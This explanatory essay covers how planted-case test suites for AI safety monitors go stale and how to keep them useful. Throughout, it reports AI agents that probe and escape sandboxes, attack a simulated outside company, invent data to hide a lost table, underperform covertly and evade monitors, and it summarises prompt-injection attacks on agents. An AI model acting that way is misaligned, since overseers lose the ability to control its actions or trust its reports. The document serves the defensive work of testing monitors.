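| Covert underperformance, noticed by staff | Does less than the user asked without saying so | The agent adds a needless prerequisite and stops there, with no stated intention to hold back | The same prerequisite, in a task that needs it |
| Attacks on real organisations, found by retrospective search | Attacks systems outside the exercise | A faulty exercise leads the agent to a simulated outside company, which it attacks | The same attack, with the company's written permission |
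| Fabricated records, found by auditing agents | Invents data to cover a loss | The agent loses a table, fills it with plausible rows and reports success | The agent restores the table from a backup and reports the loss |

The second column is the hardest to fill in, because the entry depends on what the investigators think went wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the prompts had told Claude that there was no internet. A red team using that account would have written tests for leaky environments. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. That conclusion calls for tests in which the environment gives the agent conflicting evidence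 and the right response is to stop.

The red team must also decide how broad to make the entry. If it copies the incident exactly, with the same exercise and the same package registry, the suite gains one family of cases and little information about similar failures elsewhere. Anthropic recreated the cybersecurity exercise and also built sandbox scenarios around ordinary software engineering, data work and running servers. Mythos 5 probed the boundary in about 60% of the runs outside cybersecurity too, so an entry confined to cybersecurity would have been too narrow.

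Once the entry is written, engineers can search the archive for earlier examples, which add natural variety to the staged ones. They can also run the original transcripts through the current monitors. When Anthropic did this with its three July incidents, its new monitors for blocking sandbox escapes caught the behaviour reliably. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards and looks mainly for sabotage, would have caught two of the incidents but probably missed the one involving Mythos 5, the most worrying of the three. Anthropic is now making that monitor more robust and has added another classifier in the meantime.

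## How test suites go stale and how to tell

Planted cases built from Anthropic's July incidents will probably be most useful in their first few months. As engineers fix the monitor to catch them and newer agents misbehave in other ways, catching these cases will become poor evidence of how well the monitor works now. Staleness is this growing gap between a suite's score and the monitor's performance on current misbehaviour. It is easy to overlook because the score usually holds steady or rises in the meantime.

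### Repairs that use up the tests

Software engineer Boris Beizer described one reason test suites go stale in the 1990 edition of his textbook *Software Testing Techniques*. He argued that every method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that the method can't find. He called this the pesticide paradox, because a farmer who keeps spraying the same pesticide ends up with a field full of insects it doesn't kill.

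Suppose a monitor misreads 100 kinds of transcript, and the test suite contains examples of 40 of them. Over a year, engineers find and fix all 40. The monitor is now better than it was and scores 100% on the suite, but it still misreads the other 60 kinds, and running the same suite every night won't reveal them.

Narrow repairs make this worse. If engineers add a line to the monitor's instructions after every miss, the instructions gradually become a description of the test suite. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi makes a similar criticism of how companies fix models. He argues that working through failures one at a time can work if it leads developers to the underlying problem, but that a developer who only patches each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb".

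### New agents and old transcripts

A stored transcript shows how one model behaved at one time. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. The system card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and found it across most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

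*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* describes OpenAI's non-adversarial tests, which did nothing to change the signals Astra gave the monitors, and its adversarial tests, which pushed Astra to evade the monitors. Under that pressure, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and in its alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

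A suite of stored Sol transcripts could not have shown any of this. Suppose that in the spring the red team recorded Sol using a colleague's password and writing in its reasoning that the password wasn't meant for it. The monitor flags that transcript. In September, Astra might use a colleague's password without writing such a sentence, and the monitor might miss it. The suite's score would stay the same, because the monitor would still flag the spring transcript.

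A drop in monitorability also makes a fall in flags harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the detection rate was the same for both models, Astra misbehaved about half as often. But if, to use invented figures, the rate was 80% for Sol and 60% for Astra, Astra misbehaved only about a third less often, and if Astra's rate was 40%, the two models misbehaved about equally often.

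The trend may continue. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year, monitoring of this kind will very probably be unable to do the job that companies now give it. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same network layers several times. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says more cautiously that some of the most useful monitoring techniques "could degrade as AI develops". If they did, a company still testing with last year's transcripts would be among the last to notice.

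Staged environments go stale too. OpenAI warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. So if testers run a new agent in an old scenario, the transcript may come from an agent that knows it is being tested.

### New tools and longer runs

The work agents do also changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Its persistence helped it solve hard problems but also gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned.

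Those evaluations tested the model rather than a monitor, but longer runs also make monitor tests less informative. If every planted case has about 40 steps, the monitor can read each one in full. In a run of 4,000 steps, the instruction that made an action unauthorised may be 3,000 steps back, outside the text the monitor receives. The detection rate on the 40-step cases would still be correct, but it would be weak evidence of how well the monitor works on longer runs.

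Safety tests for chatbots have aged in a similar way. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports on an Anthropic paper of 13 November 2026, which argues that single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real situations. Anthropic wants tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

### New attacks: from 11% to 81%

When an outsider causes the misbehaviour, attack methods also change, and new attacks can succeed far more often than old ones. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published a technical blog post about agent hijacking, a type of prompt injection. The institute tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, an open-source set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. The strongest new attack, developed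 with red-teamers from the institute's British counterpart, succeeded 81% of the time.

The testers developed the new attacks on a sample of tasks in one simulated workplace, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The attacks also worked well in AgentDojo's other environments, so the 81% result wasn't specific to the tasks they had practised on.

The study measured how well an agent resisted attacks, not how often a monitor detected them. A year of aging explains only part of the 70-point gap, because the old attacks were general, while the red-teamers designed the new ones for this model. The result shows how misleading a good score on published attacks can be once someone makes a serious effort to find others.

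The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That September, the center used agent-hijacking tests to compare DeepSeek's models with American ones. The 81% figure is for a model that is now about two years old. OpenAI says Astra resists such attacks significantly better than Sol did, so the figure is no guide to current agents.

Later in 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of the 12 published defences they examined failed against attackers who adapted to them, although many had done very well on fixed tests.

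### Leaked cases and wrong answers

A suite can also lose value when a model is trained on it. Staged transcripts sit in repositories and logs, which a company may later use as training data. A monitor or agent built on that model may then recognise the tests.

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI measured this kind of effect in 2024 with school arithmetic. They wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set, and tested many language models on both. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and models that were better at reproducing the old problems word for word tended to have larger gaps. Many of the strongest models had almost no gap, so leakage is worth checking for but may not explain much of a high score.

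One precaution is to put a canary string, a long random sequence of characters, in every test file. Developers can then search training data for the string and remove any files that contain it. If a trained model can complete the string, this filtering failed.

The expected answers also become wrong, because permissions change, as with the coding agent that gains authority over a second folder, and so do opinions about what matters. When OpenAI added monitoring for its long-running model, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one of them, the model explored other machines without good reason, and tried but failed to explore some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI published this judgement on 20 July 2026, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face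 breach, in which agents had moved between machines inside its research environment. Someone grading the same transcript a week later might well have been stricter.

Even carefully built test sets contain mistakes. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. At that rate, a suite of 200 cases would have about seven wrong labels. A monitor that judged every transcript correctly would score 96.5%, so one that scores 98% must have misjudged at least three of the mislabeled cases, perhaps because engineers tuned it to match the labels.

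Automatic graders can also fail without warning. If a program counts a planted case as caught only when the monitor's report contains the word "flag", the score will drop sharply when a new version of the monitor writes "needs urgent review" instead. An inflated score is harder to notice. If the planted case involves a deleted folder, a grader that counts any mention of the folder as a catch can inflate the score for years. Engineers can test a grader on 50 hand-marked reports and repeat the check whenever the monitor or the grader changes.

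### Comparing the old suite with a fresh set

The most direct check is to have people who did not tune the monitor write new cases, and to run the monitor on both sets. In this invented example, every fresh case comes from its own scenario:

| | Caught | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old suite | 196 of 200 | 98% | 95% to 99.5% |
| Fresh set | 45 of 60 | 75% | 63% to 84% |

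Luck can't explain the gap, because a monitor with a true detection rate of 98% would miss one or two of the 60 fresh cases, and this one missed 15. The 75% rate is the better estimate of how the monitor will do on the next new case, but its interval is wide, so the company should quote the two together. Pooling the sets gives 241 of 260, or 93%, which doesn't describe performance on either set and would rise if the company simply kept more old cases.

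The gap doesn't show why the monitor did worse, since the fresh cases may just be harder. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but finished in nearly the same order on both sets. The researchers concluded that the drop probably came from slightly harder photographs rather than from a decade of tuning against the old test set.

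Engineers can separate the two explanations with a control, a plain monitor with brief instructions that nobody has tuned on either set:

| Monitor | Old suite | Fresh set | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tuned | 98% | 75% | 23 points |
| Control, possible result A | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| Control, possible result B | 70% | 48% | 22 points |

In both results, tuning added 28 points on the old cases. In result A, the new cases are about as hard as the old ones, but tuning added only seven points on them, so most of the gain came from fitting the monitor to the suite. In result B, the new cases are harder for any monitor, but tuning added 27 points on them, so the repairs carried over well.

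Result B doesn't show whether the fresh cases are hard because current agents are hard to read or because the new scenarios are trickier. Running the old scenarios again with the current agent helps separate the two causes. If the monitor catches 88% of those new transcripts, about ten of the 23 points come from the change of agent and the remaining 13 from the new scenarios.

The next step is to read the 15 misses and repair the monitor, but after that the set is no longer fresh. A company can keep some cases fresh by letting engineers read only half of them and holding back the rest until after the repair. With only 30 cases in each half, though, the second measurement will be rough.

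A fresh test set also needs new harmless transcripts that resemble harmful ones. The monitor may have learned not to flag the old harmless transcripts, just as it learned to flag the old harmful ones, and then its measured false alarm rate will also be too low.

### Cheaper signs of age

Fresh sets take a lot of work, and a company can get some warning from records it already has. It can sort the planted cases by date and compare the monitor's score when it first met them with its score today. For a company that adds 50 cases every quarter, the table might look like this:

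| Cases written in | Score on first run | Score today |
|---|---:|---:|
| January to March | 74% | 98% |
| April to June | 76% | 98% |
| July to September | 74% | 94% |
| October to December | 76% | 76% |

The monitor's average score has risen from 74% in January to about 92% today, but it may not have improved as much as that suggests. As the middle column shows, it still misses about 25% of new cases every quarter, despite a year of repairs. Perhaps the repairs were too narrow. Or perhaps the monitor did improve, but the agents or the red team became harder to deal with at the same pace, in which case the repairs were worth making. Running January's monitor on December's cases would show which explanation is right. If January's version catches only 55% of them, the monitor has improved.

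Teams can also track the number of new misses in each run. If successive runs find 12, 7, 3, 1 and then 0, either the monitor has become very good or the suite can no longer expose the monitor's remaining weaknesses. The count is the same in both cases, but engineers can tell the two apart by deliberately weakening a copy of the monitor, for example by swapping its model for a smaller one or deleting half its instructions. If the weakened copy also scores 98%, the suite has become too easy to show whether a change harms the monitor.

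Engineers can also list the tools that agents used last month and check which appear in any planted case. If the suite covers 31 of 44 tools but the other 13 account for half of all tool calls, the suite reflects an earlier version of the agents' work. The check takes an afternoon and requires no judgement about misbehaviour.

Real incidents are the best evidence of whether a test suite has gone stale, though there are usually few. For each one, someone can record whether it matched a catalogue entry with planted cases, matched only a broad heading, or matched nothing. Suppose eight of last year's ten incidents matched an entry and two matched only a heading, while this year four matched an entry, four matched only a heading, and two matched nothing. With so few incidents the shift could be chance, but the new ones would still be worth reading. The record should also include whether the monitor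 missed the incident, since it can miss one that matches an entry. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model would have been an early sign of a stale suite, because they matched none of the tests OpenAI was using.

Some warnings come before any incident, such as the monitorability results that OpenAI has promised to publish with new models. If a model's monitorability falls as Astra's did, anyone monitoring it should replace old transcripts immediately instead of waiting for the next quarterly review.

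### Keeping a suite useful

A company needs old cases and new ones for different reasons, so it makes sense to keep them apart:

| Set | Who sees the cases | What the score is for |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Everyone on the monitoring team | Checking that old faults stay fixed |
| Fresh | Its authors, then everyone after the first run | Estimating the current detection rate |
| Secret | A small group outside the monitoring team | Checking that repairs work on unseen cases |
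| Anchor | The same small group | Comparing monitors over several years |

Scores on the regression set should be close to 100%, and the report should list each failure individually because it is a fault that came back. When preparing Astra, OpenAI likewise used regression tests to check that the model resisted previously found jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), and separately ran new rounds of automated red-teaming with its latest attackers.

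A secret test set loses a little value each time someone uses its score to make a decision, even if no engineer reads the cases. Suppose 20 versions of a monitor all have a true detection rate of 80%, and the team tries each on 100 secret cases. If their errors are unrelated, the highest-scoring version will score about 87%. A team that picks it will report a seven-point improvement that is due only to chance. Limiting the team to one score per release, and having the outside group give only the total, slows this loss of value.

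Red-teamers have habits, and engineers learn them. If one person always has the agent apologise after deleting something, the monitor may learn to look for apologies. Replacing a third of the authors each quarter brings in new habits while keeping some people who know the rules. Outside assessors can also contribute test cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's promise to give Apollo Research the tools and computing power for independent tests. If Apollo produced transcripts and OpenAI could keep them, they would be test cases from people with no stake in the monitor's score.

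Whenever agents get a new model, the red team should also regenerate transcripts. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which has a new model continue from recorded sessions, does part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. Those tests were of forecasts about models, and the models are now old, but the result is some evidence that material from real sessions resembles later use.

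Regenerated transcripts need new labels. If the old agent deleted the other team's folder in all 100 runs and the new one does so in only 30, the other 70 are no longer planted cases. The red team could instruct the new agent to misbehave in those 70, but an agent told to misbehave may do it differently from one that misbehaves on its own. It is probably better to keep the 30, use some of the others as benign lookalikes, and write new scenarios to bring the number of planted cases back to 100.

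The remaining job is to remove cases, and the company should write the rules for this before it sees any results. If somebody decides afterwards that ten of the 34 misses behind the earlier 83% were "unrealistic", the score becomes 87%. A reasonable rule might be:

- Retire a case if the tool or permission it depends on no longer exists.
- Correct the label, or retire the case, if two reviewers who don't know the monitor's answer agree that the label is wrong.
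- Move a case out of the fresh, secret or anchor set if engineers have tuned on it or a model may have trained on it.
- Move a case to a less frequent run if every version of the monitor has caught it for a year and a similar case stays in the main suite.
- Never retire a case because the monitor misses it.

Moving an easy case out of the main suite is safer than deleting it. An engineer who tidies up the monitor's instructions years later may remove the line that fixed an old fault, and rerunning the case could reveal that the fault has returned. Transcripts also take up little storage.

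### The price of changing the tests

Every change to the suite makes this year's score harder to compare with last year's. Even small changes can distort the comparison. In 1986, the National Assessment of Educational Progress reported a sudden fall in the reading scores of American 9- and 17-year-olds that was too steep to be believable. Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick investigated and reported in 1990 that apparently minor changes to the test booklets, such as the order of the questions and the time allowed, explained much of the fall. Beaton advised keeping the measure the same when measuring change.

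If a company never changed its monitor tests, they would eventually become useless. The National Assessment of Educational Progress compromised by running two kinds of test. One has stayed mostly the same since the 1970s to show long-term trends, while the other changes with what schools teach.

An anchor set is a fixed group of planted cases and lookalikes that nobody tunes on and that every version of the monitor is tested on. If version 12 catches 78% of the anchor cases and version 15 catches 85%, the monitor has probably improved on that kind of material, even if the rest of the suite has changed. A set of 100 cases is too small to show a seven-point improvement reliably, so the anchor set probably needs several hundred, and they should come from many scenarios.

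For a single change of suite, it is cheaper to run the old monitor once on the new suite, so that both versions of the monitor have a score on the same cases. The only expense is computing time, as long as the company has kept a working copy of the old monitor. Keeping one may be difficult if the monitor uses another company's model and the supplier has withdrawn it.

Anchor sets also go stale. After three years, the agents in the transcripts will be long out of use, and a monitor's anchor score could rise while its detection rate on current misbehaviour falls. A company can replace part of the anchor set each year, perhaps a fifth, and run the same monitor on the old and new versions to link them. Each link adds some error, so a comparison over one year is much more reliable than one over five.

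Most of the effort should probably go into writing fresh cases. At three hours each, 60 new cases a quarter take 720 hours a year, a bit less than half of one person's working time. A company that can't spare those hours could write 60 a year, timed to events such as a new model or tool. The scores would be less frequent, but each would apply to agents the company was using.

How long a score stays valid depends on how fast things change, so no fixed number of months will suit every company. monika_j and Hobbhahn want evaluators to test the claim that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment. Because test results go out of date, a claim like this needs a date, the monitor version and the names of the agents' models. When one of those models changes, the company should treat the old detection rate as out of date until it has tested the monitor on the new model.
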